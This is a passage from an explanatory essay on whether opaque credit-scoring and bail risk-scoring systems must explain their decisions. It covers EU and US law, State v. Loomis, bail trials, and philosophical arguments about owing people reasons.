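In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court considered what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

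This rules out the explanation that our clerk produced earlier by multiplying for 24 days. The Court also did not require companies to use interpretable models. It suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which a bank can provide even if it uses a neural network.

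A counterfactual can also show an applicant that she was rejected because of a combination of factors. The bank could tell our borrower that it would have lent to her if she had either stayed at her old address or had a steady income. The reason codes "length of residence" and "temporary or irregular employment" list both factors but don't show that she was rejected only because they occurred together.

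But a bank can choose a convenient counterfactual and leave out others, as the earlier example of changing jobs showed. An applicant may also learn little about the whole procedure from one changed fact. National courts will have to decide how many counterfactuals are enough and whether a company must add a general description of its scoring. Until they do, a lender that uses a neural network has a plausible way to comply with the GDPR, but can't be sure that its explanations are sufficient.

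Data protection authorities have fined companies that explained too little. In 2023 the Berlin authority fined a bank €300,000 after its system rejected a credit card application from a man with a high income and a good credit record, and the bank gave him only general information about its scoring. In 2025 the Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not properly answering requests for reasons from creditworthy customers its system had rejected. Neither case settles how regulators would treat a company that gave detailed but inaccurate explanations.

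#### The AI Act and the new consumer credit rules

Article 22 covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing, which is a significant weakness. If a loan officer genuinely considers each application and doesn't rely strongly on the score, the article may not apply. Two newer laws partly close this gap.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the main elements of that decision. The Act lists assessing individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The article covers decisions made on the basis of a system's output, so it can still apply when a human makes the final decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

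In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and it isn't clear whether this also delays Article 86. The article is in the chapter on enforcement and remedies, not in the postponed chapter on high-risk systems, so an applicant could argue that her right to an explanation has applied since August 2026, as originally planned. A bank could reply that the right depends on a system being high-risk, and that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. I think the bank's argument is stronger if the postponement covers those rules, but an applicant loses little by citing Article 86 alongside the GDPR.

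The new consumer credit directive is more useful to her. EU countries have had to apply it since 20 November 2026. If a lender's credit assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. She can give her own view and ask a person to review both the assessment and the decision. The lender must also tell a rejected applicant that it used automated processing and that she has these rights. Each country has to write the directive into its own law, so the details may differ.

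The rules demand quite different things from a bank with a neural network:

| Rule | What the applicant can get | Can a bank with a neural network comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | The main factors | Yes, if it can show that they are accurate |
| Colorado statute, before a decision | Notice of use | Yes, easily |
| Colorado statute, after a refusal | The system's role, with details of its data on request | Yes, though a proper human review requires the main factors |
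| Colorado's August draft | The main factors, scores and inferences | Only if it can explain its own system's output |
| California regulations | The logic and the output, on request | Probably, depending on how much detail "logic" requires |
| GDPR | The procedure and principles actually applied | Probably, with counterfactuals or a similar method |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably, once the article applies |
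| Consumer credit directive | An explanation of the assessment and its logic, and a human review | Probably, subject to national law |

None of these rules requires the bank to explain what the hidden units represent or how training set the weights. The European rules come closest to requiring an explanation of the mechanism, but the Court of Justice has made clear that applicants don't need a complete technical description.

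### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies often object that explaining a credit score would reveal a valuable formula. German courts used to be sympathetic. In 2014, the Federal Court of Justice held that the credit bureau SCHUFA did not have to disclose how it weighted different facts.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice ruled that a company that wants to withhold information from an applicant as a trade secret must show it to a data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court also ruled that a country can't have a general rule that trade secrets override the right of access.

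This solution works well when a scoring method is secret, but does little when it is opaque. A judge can read a credit bureau's hidden points table and decide what to disclose. But a judge who is given two million weights will be no better informed than our clerk, and will need an expert to test the network.

Trade secrecy is also a weaker objection to disclosing reasons than to disclosing formulas. For decades, Regulation B has required American lenders to disclose the principal reasons for a rejection, and a letter listing four short reasons reveals very little about a model's weights. Someone who collected thousands of letters and applications might learn more, but a competitor would usually find it easier to train its own model.

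Lenders also worry that applicants will *game* the system by changing facts that affect their scores without becoming more likely to repay. The risk of this depends on which fact the applicant changes. If the bank tells our borrower that her debts are too high and she pays some of them off, she has probably become more likely to repay, but if she changes jobs only to get the loan, as in the earlier example, she may have become less likely to.

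A bank has reason to fear that applicants will use an explanation to lower their risk scores without lowering their risk, but the fault is in its model. If changing one fact about themselves easily lets people do this, the bank should ask whether to use that fact at all. Secrecy is easier to defend when a lender is trying to detect deliberate deception. Colorado's statute accordingly excludes explanations that would compromise fraud prevention or controls against money laundering. In Europe, a lender could presumably raise the danger of gaming when a court weighs its claim to secrecy, but *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* provides no separate exemption for it.

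### How good the reasons are in practice

Enforcement in the United States has mostly concerned reasons that people got wrong or invented. In 2023 the CFPB ordered Citibank to pay $25.9 million over discrimination against credit card applicants whom its staff believed to be Armenian American. According to the CFPB, employees hid the discrimination by giving applicants false reasons. The employees knew the real reason, so a more transparent model would not have helped. A rejected applicant who reads a plausible phrase such as "limited credit experience" usually cannot tell whether it came from an attribution, an employee's carelessness or a lie.

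In 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, over its use of algorithms in lending. The state's allegations covered unfair disparities between groups and the notices Earnest sent to rejected applicants.

FinRegLab, a research organisation, and researchers at Stanford evaluated commercial tools that select reasons for a credit model's decisions. Some tools could reliably identify facts that had led to a refusal, even when the model was complex, but the tools varied in quality and none was best at everything. This is good evidence that a lender can find useful reasons for a complex model's decisions, but each lender still needs to test its tool on its own model to show that it has done so.

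The bank could run such a test for our borrower by changing the facts named in her letter to more favourable values, running the network again and checking whether her score fell more than when it changed other facts. If it repeated this for several thousand rejected applicants, it would learn how often its letters named facts that made little difference. Regulation B doesn't explicitly require the bank to publish the result.

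In 2019 several Apple Card customers complained publicly that the card's issuer, Goldman Sachs, had given women much lower credit limits than their husbands. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. The bank could identify the factors behind the disputed decisions, such as income, debts and missed payments. Those explanations could help a woman understand why her limit was lower than her husband's, but finding out whether the bank had treated women unfairly required data on other applicants.

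## Risk scores in bail and sentencing

The rules on credit do not help our defendant, who first heard of his risk score at a bail hearing. The judge had to decide whether to release a man who had not been convicted. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that this decision usually involves predicting whether the person will miss a later court date and whether he will commit a new crime before the case ends. Arizona and Iowa tell judges to consider both risks, while New York's law focuses on missed court dates.

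The judge can release the defendant on a signed promise to return (called a *signature bond* in Wisconsin courts) or require cash bail. A defendant who can't pay often stays in jail, even though the judge hasn't ordered him detained. The judge has a police officer's account of the arrest, and may hear from the defence lawyer about the defendant's job and family.

A risk score can help a judge predict whether a defendant will miss a court date, but it doesn't determine how likely that must be before a court may hold someone in jail. Even with a perfectly accurate score, the judge would still have to make and justify a decision.

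### A published formula and a secret one

The *Public Safety Assessment* (PSA) is a points table that many courts could print on a single page. It uses nine facts, eight about the current case and criminal history and one about age, to produce separate scores for missed court dates and new arrests, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) gives these points for the first score:

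| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| Another charge was pending at the time of the offence | 1 |
| Any prior conviction | 1 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for two or more |
| Any missed court date more than two years ago | 1 |

Suppose our defendant has one past conviction, no other pending charge and two missed court dates from last year. He gets 5 of the 7 possible points. If both missed dates were more than two years old, he would get 2. If the court had confused him with somebody else and he had never missed a date, his correct score would be 1. A program then converts the points to a scale from one to six.

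Many courts add a local rule that turns the scores into a recommendation, such as cash bail. Like the bank's threshold, this rule reflects how much risk the county will tolerate. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) states that the PSA does not replace the judge's discretion. The same organisation's *PSA Requirements* (2022) obliges courts to show all nine facts and all three scores in each defendant's report. Staff may not calculate the scores by hand, in case they make mistakes, but a defence lawyer can still check them that way.

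The commercial program COMPAS scores people from one to ten using their criminal file and an interview. The R Street Institute (2023) lists the kinds of facts it considers, including criminal history, substance use, family, employment and living situation, but notes that the company does not disclose the specifics. *Psychological AI* points out that outsiders don't know whether COMPAS uses a linear regression or some nonlinear combination of the facts.

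Nobody has published evidence that COMPAS is a neural network, and its opacity seems to come from secrecy rather than complexity. The PSA is neither secret nor complex, but a defendant may still find it unfamiliar and may want to know why two missed court dates are worth four points rather than three. The developers set the points using past cases, which the table doesn't show.

### State v. Loomis

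The best-known ruling on a secret risk score is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk on all three scales, along with a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison, or for how long.

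The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores. He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that the court's use of COMPAS scores at his sentencing violated his right to due process, which in Wisconsin includes a right to a sentence based on accurate information. The company that made COMPAS, then named Northpointe and now equivant, treated its method as a trade secret, so he could not check how COMPAS had weighed the facts. He also objected that the scores described groups rather than him, and that they took his gender into account.

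All seven justices rejected his appeal. They reasoned that Loomis had seen the same COMPAS report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how many times police had arrested him (12). He could have corrected any wrong answers and argued that other information showed the scores were mistaken.

The score could still be wrong even if all 21 answers were correct. If the formula contained an error, or gave too much weight to arrests that never led to a conviction, Loomis could not have found the problem by checking the answers. Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, argues that the court failed to protect Loomis's due process rights. The dispute over gender supports this criticism, because neither side could prove how the software used it. Loomis believed that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared men with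 other men. The court decided that using gender was acceptable because it made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender.

The court did limit how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and a score may not be the determining factor in whether someone can safely live under supervision in the community. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report with COMPAS scores has to include these limits and five warnings:

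- The company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs facts and calculates scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares people with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
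- The company developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

A judge can learn from these warnings that the scores may be unreliable, but not whether a particular score is wrong. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. She also thought the court was wrong to refuse a brief from Northpointe. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges may *consider* a score but not *rely* on it.

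That distinction is hard to apply. The trial judge said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. If so, the secrecy did not harm Loomis, but the score was also of no use. If a score does change a sentence, the defendant cannot examine how it was calculated.

The trial judge said the scores reinforced his own view of Loomis's history. But the answers in the COMPAS report included how often Loomis had returned to custody while on parole and faced new charges while on probation. If the formula used those answers, the judge may have counted the same history twice. He could not have ruled this out without knowing how the formula worked.

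The ruling doesn't settle our defendant's case, because it binds only Wisconsin's courts and Loomis challenged risk scores in sentencing, not bail. The court also expected its warnings to change as new research appeared. The United States Supreme Court never heard the case. Chesterman (2020), in *Through A Glass, Darkly*, notes that when a formula is secret, a court can order the company to produce it. Such an order would probably have given Loomis's lawyers most of the information they wanted.

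### A simulation of bail in New York

A court might still want a complicated program if it predicted much better than judges do. The most influential evidence for this comes from Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who studied New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013. Their program was a large set of small decision trees rather than a neural network, but its whole calculation was also hard to follow. It used only information that judges had at the hearing.

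The main difficulty was that nobody knows whether the people judges detained would have come to court. The records of released people are an imperfect guide, because a judge may have detained someone over something in the courtroom that the records don't show. Two people with identical records may therefore have posed different risks.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others in similar cases. Suppose that a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 miss court, and a strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, of whom 15 miss court. The program then selects 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to detain. If 6 of those 10 missed court, then 12 of the remaining 80 did. The program would have released as many people as the strict judge, with three fewer missing court. Every outcome in this comparison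 is known because the lenient judge released all 90 people.

The method can't show what would happen if the program could also release people whom the lenient judge had detained. To estimate this, Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that detained people would have behaved like similar people whom judges had released, and then checked how much the results depended on this assumption. In one simulation, the program could either reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent without detaining more people, or detain up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing missed court dates.

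These gains suggest that many judges could predict better. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports Rambachan's later estimate that at least 20 percent of New York City's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting risk. But the gains are hypothetical because they assume that the program makes the decisions, whereas a real judge can ignore it, misunderstand it or follow it only for certain defendants. Better predictions can also be unfair. Other researchers used New York data to estimate that a sophisticated machine-learning program discriminated against Black defendants, even though its training data did not include race.

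### What judges do when they see a score

To find out what happens in an actual courtroom, Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated the scores for every case. If the case number was even, the judge received a printout of the scores, the recommendation, and the defendant's age and criminal history. If it was odd, the judge decided without the printout. The first results covered 1,891 people, and the two groups turned out almost the same:

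| | Without the PSA (943 people) | With the PSA (948 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| Committed a new crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| Committed a new violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Imai and colleagues found signs that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, but they call this evidence only suggestive.

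The judge gave the printout some weight. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used slightly updated data from the same trial. The judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in about 70 percent of cases when the judge had not seen it, and seeing it raised this by 5.6 percentage points. The share of people who had to pay cash bail hardly changed, so the printout seems to have had more effect on who had to pay than on how many people did. When the judge and the PSA disagreed, the PSA's recommendation was usually harsher.

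It is harder to tell whether these decisions were better, because we again don't know how everyone would have behaved on a signature bond. Suppose we count it as a mistake to require cash bail from someone who would have come to court anyway, or to give a signature bond to someone who then misses court. Then

share of mistakes = A − B + C

Here A is the share of all defendants who would come to court if they got a signature bond, B is the share who got one and came, and C is the share who got one and missed court. Nobody can observe A. But the trial split defendants into two groups at random, so A should be about the same in both, and it cancels out when we subtract one group's mistakes from the other's.

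In the first results, 487 of the 943 people in the group without the PSA got a signature bond and came to court, and 218 got one and missed court, so C − B is −28.5 percentage points. In the group with the PSA, the figures were 484 and 221 out of 948, so C − B is −27.7 points. By this measure, the judge's error rate was about 0.8 points higher with the PSA, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant improvement.

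They also estimated that if the court had simply followed the PSA's recommendations, it would have made significantly more mistakes about missed court dates and violent crime than the judge did. In particular, it would have required cash bail from more people who would not have offended. Replacing the judge with a large language model also led to worse decisions.

The judge had a published points table and the facts behind each score, so opacity can't explain why the PSA helped so little. The trial is good evidence that a readable score doesn't automatically improve a judge's decisions, but it covered only one county and can't show how judges would respond to a secret score or a neural network.

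In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions in which judges overrode an algorithm's recommendation. In these cases, 90 percent of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The remaining judges were more accurate than the algorithm.

These findings are compatible with the results from Dane County. A judge may handle most cases well and still choose poorly when overriding a recommendation. The quality of the recommendations may also differ from place to place. Part of the PSA's poor performance in Dane County could come from the local rule that turned scores into cash bail recommendations, rather than from the scores themselves. A county could make that rule more lenient without changing any of the points.

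In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider research and concludes that such tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions. Researchers have since run another randomised trial of the PSA, this time in Utah. *Triage Score* (2026) uses the trial's data to compare judges alone, judges with the PSA and the PSA alone, and to look for ways to improve the scores. It also uses what police wrote about each arrest, which the PSA leaves out.

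### Auditing a score without its formula

Researchers can learn a lot about a secret score by comparing it with what people later did. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica did this for about 10,000 defendants whom COMPAS had scored in Broward County, Florida. It reported that Black defendants were much more likely than white defendants to get a high-risk rating and then not reoffend, while white defendants were more likely to get a low-risk rating and then reoffend. Northpointe disputed the analysis, arguing that the scores were fair because a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

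Both claims can be true at once. Suppose police later arrest 50 people from one group of 100 and 20 people from another group of 100. A program rates 60 people in the first group and 20 in the second as high-risk, and 60 percent of those rated high-risk in each group are later arrested. The program wrongly flags 24 of the 50 people in the first group who are not arrested, or 48 percent. In the second group, it wrongly flags 8 of 80, or 10 percent.

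Anyone with the scores and the arrest records can calculate both comparisons, but which one matters more is a question about fairness. Northpointe's secrecy did not prevent such an audit, and publishing the formula would not have settled the dispute. A court could audit a neural network in the same way. However, Loomis could not have learned from any audit of this kind whether COMPAS had made a mistake about him or how it had used his gender.

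### What an explanation would add in court

If the court used the PSA, our defendant could see that four of his five points came from two missed court dates. He could then show that one of the dates belonged to someone else, or tell the judge that he had been in hospital. If the scoring method were secret, he could still check the dates, but he would not know whether they had affected his score. If the score came from a neural network, he could learn nearly as much from a counterfactual explanation as from the PSA's table, but only if the network's owner allowed the test and someone could do it before the hearing.

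An explanation would help the judge avoid counting the same fact twice. When the prosecutor emphasises the missed dates, a judge who knows the PSA can see that they are already in the score. When the defence lawyer says the defendant has a steady job, the judge knows this is new information, because employment is not one of the nine facts. COMPAS does consider employment, but the judge can't tell how much it affected a particular score. Knowing what a score leaves out should help a judge choose better reasons for overriding it, although the results from Dane County suggest we shouldn't expect too much.

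An appeal court needs an explanation for a different purpose, because it has to decide whether the trial judge used proper reasons. In Wisconsin, someone who claims that a judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, which is close to impossible if the factor is part of a secret formula. Justice Abrahamson wanted trial judges to record the strengths, weaknesses and relevance of any risk tool they considered. A judge could do this fairly easily for a points table, but for a neural network the record would have to include an expert's tests of the defendant's own score.

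## Arguments over accepting decisions without explanation

A court that has an expert test a defendant's score accepts that it owes him some explanation of the score. Not everyone agrees that it does. Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, argued for requiring explanations in a 2018 report on AI to the French government. In the chapter *What are the Ethics of AI?*, Villani and his team grant that deep networks generally perform better than models that are easier to explain, and that nobody can realistically trace a decision through millions of weights. They still insist that "as a society, we cannot allow certain important decisions to be taken without explanation". They think an explanation matters far more when a network helps decide on a loan than when it labels a single picture, where it matters fairly little.

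Geoffrey Hinton, whose work in the 1980s did much to establish neural networks, has defended accepting unexplained decisions. The University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* describes how he wrote a "2" by hand and asked what made it a two. Whatever characteristics people name, he said, he can show them a handwritten two that has none of them. Radiologists can't fully explain how they read a scan either, so he sees no special problem with a network that can't explain its reading. The article adds that patients and their families will care most about getting an accurate diagnosis in time.

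Suppose a program finds 90 of every 100 tumours but gives no explanation, while a radiologist finds 80 and can describe the shadows on the scan. A patient with a tumour who chooses the radiologist doubles her risk of a missed diagnosis, from 10 percent to 20. Few people would want the law to make her use the radiologist.

Both sides could be right about their own examples. A patient and her hospital both want a scan to show the truth about the tumour, whereas a borrower wants a loan and the bank wants its money back. Much of the dispute is about whether reasoning that suits the patient's choice also applies to a decision that one party imposes on another.

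### Why an institution might owe people reasons

We can write out the case for requiring explanations in steps:

1. An institution that makes an important decision against a person owes that person a justification.
2. It can't justify the decision to her without telling her its reasons, in terms that she can understand and dispute.
3. If the decision depends on a score that nobody can explain, the institution can't tell her its reasons.
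4. So an institution that makes important decisions in this way withholds something it owes.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true, but the third is the easiest to weaken. A bank can rerun the network with altered applications and often establish that a recent move and an irregular income made the difference in a score, even if nobody knows what the hidden units represent. The argument then applies only when such tests give no reliable answer.

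A defender can reply that a fact that tipped the score isn't yet a reason to refuse the loan. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) suggests that the workings of a black box arguably can't count as reasons, because people can't follow or evaluate them. On that view, a borrower who is told "length of residence" knows where to look for a reason, but the bank still has to explain why her length of residence should matter.

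Villani's team relies on the second premise when it says that decisions nobody can explain are hard to justify. But an institution can sometimes justify a procedure without having any reason for a particular result. If a good school has too few places and holds a lottery, it can tell the parents of a child who lost why it used a lottery, but there is no further reason why their child lost. A bank might likewise say that it puts every application through the network that makes the fewest mistakes. The comparison is imperfect because a high risk score, unlike a lottery loss, is a claim about the person. A borrower whom the bank treats as unlikely to repay can fairly ask what about her supports that claim.

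The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends the first premise by arguing that people need reasons in order to plan and to advocate for themselves. If the borrower is thinking of moving again in the spring, she needs to know beforehand that the bank may refuse her a loan because of the move. Once the bank has refused her, she needs to know which fact to dispute. The defendant has to speak up for himself at once, and his lawyer may have only a few minutes to decide whether to talk about the missed court dates or the steady job. This defence limits the premise, because people can plan and argue with a list of the main facts and a few counterfactuals, without an account of the hidden units.

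*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) summarises the view of Seth Lazar, also a philosopher, who starts from power instead. Some automated systems now shape what people may know, what they may have and what their options are. Lazar holds that those who design and deploy such systems owe the public enough reasons for a reasonable person to determine whether they are governing legitimately. Letters to individual applicants wouldn't fulfil this duty. A bank could send every rejected applicant an accurate letter without anyone outside the bank knowing that it refused almost everyone who had recently moved, so the public couldn't judge the policy.

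Abiri himself argues instead from legitimacy, by which he means a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that others exercise it rightfully. Opacity undermines this belief because even a correct decision looks arbitrary to people who can't follow the reasons for it. He compares the position of AI with that of social media companies, which gave huge numbers of people new ways to speak and organise but still faced a public that asked why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech. This is a fair warning to anyone who defends a credit network by its error rate alone. But people's beliefs about legitimacy can be mistaken, since a bank might win acceptance with friendly letters while treating its applicants unjustly. Abiri's argument therefore gives institutions a prudential reason to explain themselves, which is weaker than the moral duty in the first premise.

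Sarid and Ben-Zvi come closer to that duty in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* (2023), arguing that giving people adequate reasons is part of respecting their agency. In their view, a public body that relies on a prediction nobody can understand always gives up some of this respect, though the loss may be small and benefits, usually efficiency, can outweigh it. Their claim is more modest than that of Villani's team, which wrote of decisions that society can't allow. A loss that efficiency can outweigh doesn't by itself prohibit a decision.

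Sarid and Ben-Zvi also worry that such decisions could together reverse what the sociologist Max Weber called "disenchantment", the long process by which people came to see the world as something they could understand. Weber saw bureaucracy as part of that process. In their view, if tax offices, immigration authorities and courts all come to rely on predictions that nobody can follow, the state as a whole could make less sense to the people living under it, even if each decision is more rational than before.

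This is a conjecture about the long run, and one could object that most people never understood the tax code. But someone who can't follow a tax bill can hire an accountant who can, while there may be nobody to hire who understands an opaque network.

The other argument for requiring explanations is practical. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) sets out two worries about doctors who can't see how a program reached its answer. They can't tell whether bias or spurious reasoning has corrupted the answer, and they have no rational way to settle a disagreement with the program. Judges can face the same difficulty. If a judge expects a defendant to return to court but the program gives a high risk score without reasons, the judge can only guess whether the score reflects something in the record that the judge missed or leaves out something the judge learned at the hearing.

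This practical argument is also the easiest to weaken, because another method might find errors and discrimination better. Large statistical comparisons probably find discrimination better than explanations of single cases. The arguments from respect and from public power don't depend on explanations being the best way to find these problems. Even if an audit proved that a bank's network never discriminated, our borrower could still object that nobody had told her why it refused her.

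### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argues that people need not understand a method before they rely on it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise moods for half a century although they are still uncertain how it works. London thinks that a patient cares more about whether a treatment works than about whether the doctor knows why. On this view, doctors can also rely on an opaque program that researchers have shown to be accurate. If a hospital rejects the more accurate program because it is opaque, more patients will get a wrong diagnosis. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) quotes his conclusion that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" without evidence of some offsetting benefit to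 patients.

Hatherley and colleagues accept that such examples are a powerful objection to banning opaque systems outright, but a doctor can use some unexplained treatments and still prefer explained ones. They also deny that a more accurate program necessarily makes patients healthier, since doctors have to interpret its output and may reject it. In a study they cite, some pathologists expected a program only to point out suspicious areas, which they would then examine themselves. One said the program didn't have to be very accurate. Hatherley and colleagues infer that users like these may care more about knowing why the program picked out an area than about its accuracy.

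London's comparison also depends on how drugs and risk scores are tested. The best evidence for an unexplained drug comes from trials in which people who took it did better than people who didn't. The evidence for a risk score is usually weaker, showing only that the score would have predicted the outcomes in old records. David Naylor, a physician who wrote a companion piece to an article of Hinton's, told the University of Toronto that most of these technologies are diagnostic tests or predictive indices, which need careful validation but can't reasonably be tested in the same way as drugs. If he is right, the analogy with lithium is weaker than it looks. He may be too pessimistic, since the researchers in Dane County ran a randomised trial of a risk score.

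Even if a credit network had passed such a trial, its decisions could still be harder to question than a doctor's. A doctor who doesn't know how lithium works can still tell a patient why *she* should take it: she has bipolar disorder, and the drug helps many people who have it. In our borrower's case, the score itself is the reason. The bank could answer that "you scored 0.62, and people who score 0.62 often default" has the same form as the doctor's statement. But the patient can question the diagnosis, ask what symptoms it rests on and get a second opinion. Our borrower can't examine her score in that way unless the bank tells her what produced it.

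The patient can also refuse the lithium, and she takes it for her own benefit. A decision to deny somebody treatment is a closer medical comparison for decisions about loans or jail. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) considers the use of AI when doctors want to withdraw treatment and others dispute it. Research has repeatedly found that such disputes get worse when people don't know what the doctors expect or the real reason for the decision, in particular whether the treatment is useless or the hospital is rationing it. A black box is poorly suited to explaining this, although the paper allows that more accurate predictions might compensate. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness demands explainability when hospitals use AI to allocate scarce resources. So even within medicine, the case for unexplained methods is weaker when treating one patient means denying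 treatment to another.

### Are people any easier to explain?

In 2019 Zerilli and colleagues argued that many proposed regulations would hold AI to a higher standard of transparency than people meet or anyone needs. Hatherley and colleagues quote Zerilli and colleagues' observation that people are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. For example, a loan officer might turn an applicant down because his manner annoyed her, but write "insufficient income" and believe it.

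The point that human decisions are opaque too is a good reply to anyone who wants a complete account of a network's hidden units. We ask a judge for the considerations she thinks support her decision, usually in a few sentences, and not for a record of her neurons. A few accurate sentences from a bank may be enough too, but the comparison with people doesn't show that the bank can leave them out. Courts and lenders had to give reasons long before they had neural networks, even though it was well known that people deceive themselves.

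Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) accept that there may be a double standard and think that the higher standard for AI is appropriate. Several reasons might justify it, the simplest being scale. A lender might have 50 loan officers who each handle 200 applications a year, one of whom wrongly refuses everybody who has recently moved. If one applicant in ten has recently moved, she wrongs 20 people a year, and a colleague might have approved them. A network that has learned the same mistake and handles all 10,000 applications wrongs 1,000 people, who have no other loan officer who might approve them.

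Giving a reason also commits a person to it. A judge who says that two missed court dates decided the matter has to treat the next defendant who missed two dates the same way or explain the difference, even if the stated reason wasn't the real one. A lawyer can ask the judge about the reason, and an appeal court can reverse the decision if the reason is bad. An explanation that a program prints beside a score commits nobody unless a person adopts it and answers for it.

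A network is easier to examine than a person in one respect. Engineers can rerun it a thousand times with one answer on a loan application changed, and the earlier runs won't affect the later ones. A loan officer put through the same test would remember the earlier applications and might try to look consistent. Defenders of AI can reasonably count this in its favour, but it also makes a bank's failure to explain a decision harder to excuse, because the bank could have run the tests.

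Everyone who looks at Hinton's handwritten digit can see that it is a two, so we can trust people's recognition of digits without knowing how they do it. Sarid and Ben-Zvi likewise do not object to a program that matches faces, however opaque it is, as long as a person can compare the photographs and check the match. They are concerned about predictions that nobody can independently verify when they receive them, such as those about bail and loan repayment.

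A biopsy may later confirm a radiologist's finding. A risk score is harder to check, because refusing a loan or jailing a defendant prevents the outcome that would have tested the score.

### Relying on experts

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, thinks that opaque systems should be compared with human experts rather than with ordinary human decisions. People routinely and reasonably rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow. They leave their homes when a meteorologist forecasts a hurricane, and take a doctor's advice without going to medical school. They do this because institutions such as licensing boards have checked that the experts know their subject. Ross therefore treats transparency as a stand-in for trustworthiness. If institutions could verify in some other way that an opaque system deserves trust, they might not need transparency.

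She doesn't think this excuses every black box. From the philosopher John Hardwig's account of when a layperson may defer to an expert, she derives three conditions for using opaque AI where a decision can seriously affect people's welfare:

- Neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the scale in question.
- Transparent models can't in practice do it.
- Nobody can satisfactorily explain the opaque model in the time available, and this is because they are unable to, rather than unwilling to spend the resources.

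A network that predicts how a drought will affect the world's food supply might meet all three of Ross's conditions. A credit network that works from ordinary records probably fails the first two, since lenders have long used points tables very widely and the FICO results suggest that such tables lose almost no accuracy. A bail network would also have difficulty meeting them, because courts already use the PSA. Ross acknowledges that her conditions rule out many current uses. The careful form of the argument from expertise therefore leads to something close to Rudin's advice to use an interpretable model where one is adequate.

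Ross disagrees with Robbins (2019), who would keep opaque AI out of morally sensitive decisions, such as those about loans. She argues that a serious effect on people's lives is a reason to examine the use of an opaque system more closely rather than ban it. She also points out that a society that refuses such a system gives up its benefits, and that this loss matters morally too, particularly when vulnerable people would have gained.

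Experts differ from networks in two ways that her conditions don't remove. A doctor's reasoning is opaque to the patient, but another doctor can follow it and say that it is wrong. In court, the other side can cross-examine an expert witness. Nobody can examine the reasoning of a network with two million weights in either way, although outsiders can check its results.

The more important difference is who chooses to trust the prediction. A family that flees a hurricane trusts the forecaster and suffers the consequences if the forecast is wrong. When a bank trusts its network, much of the harm from a wrong refusal falls on the borrower, who never agreed to trust the network. A man may reasonably follow his doctor's advice without understanding it, but that doesn't entitle him to lock his neighbour indoors on the same doctor's word, at least not without telling the neighbour why.

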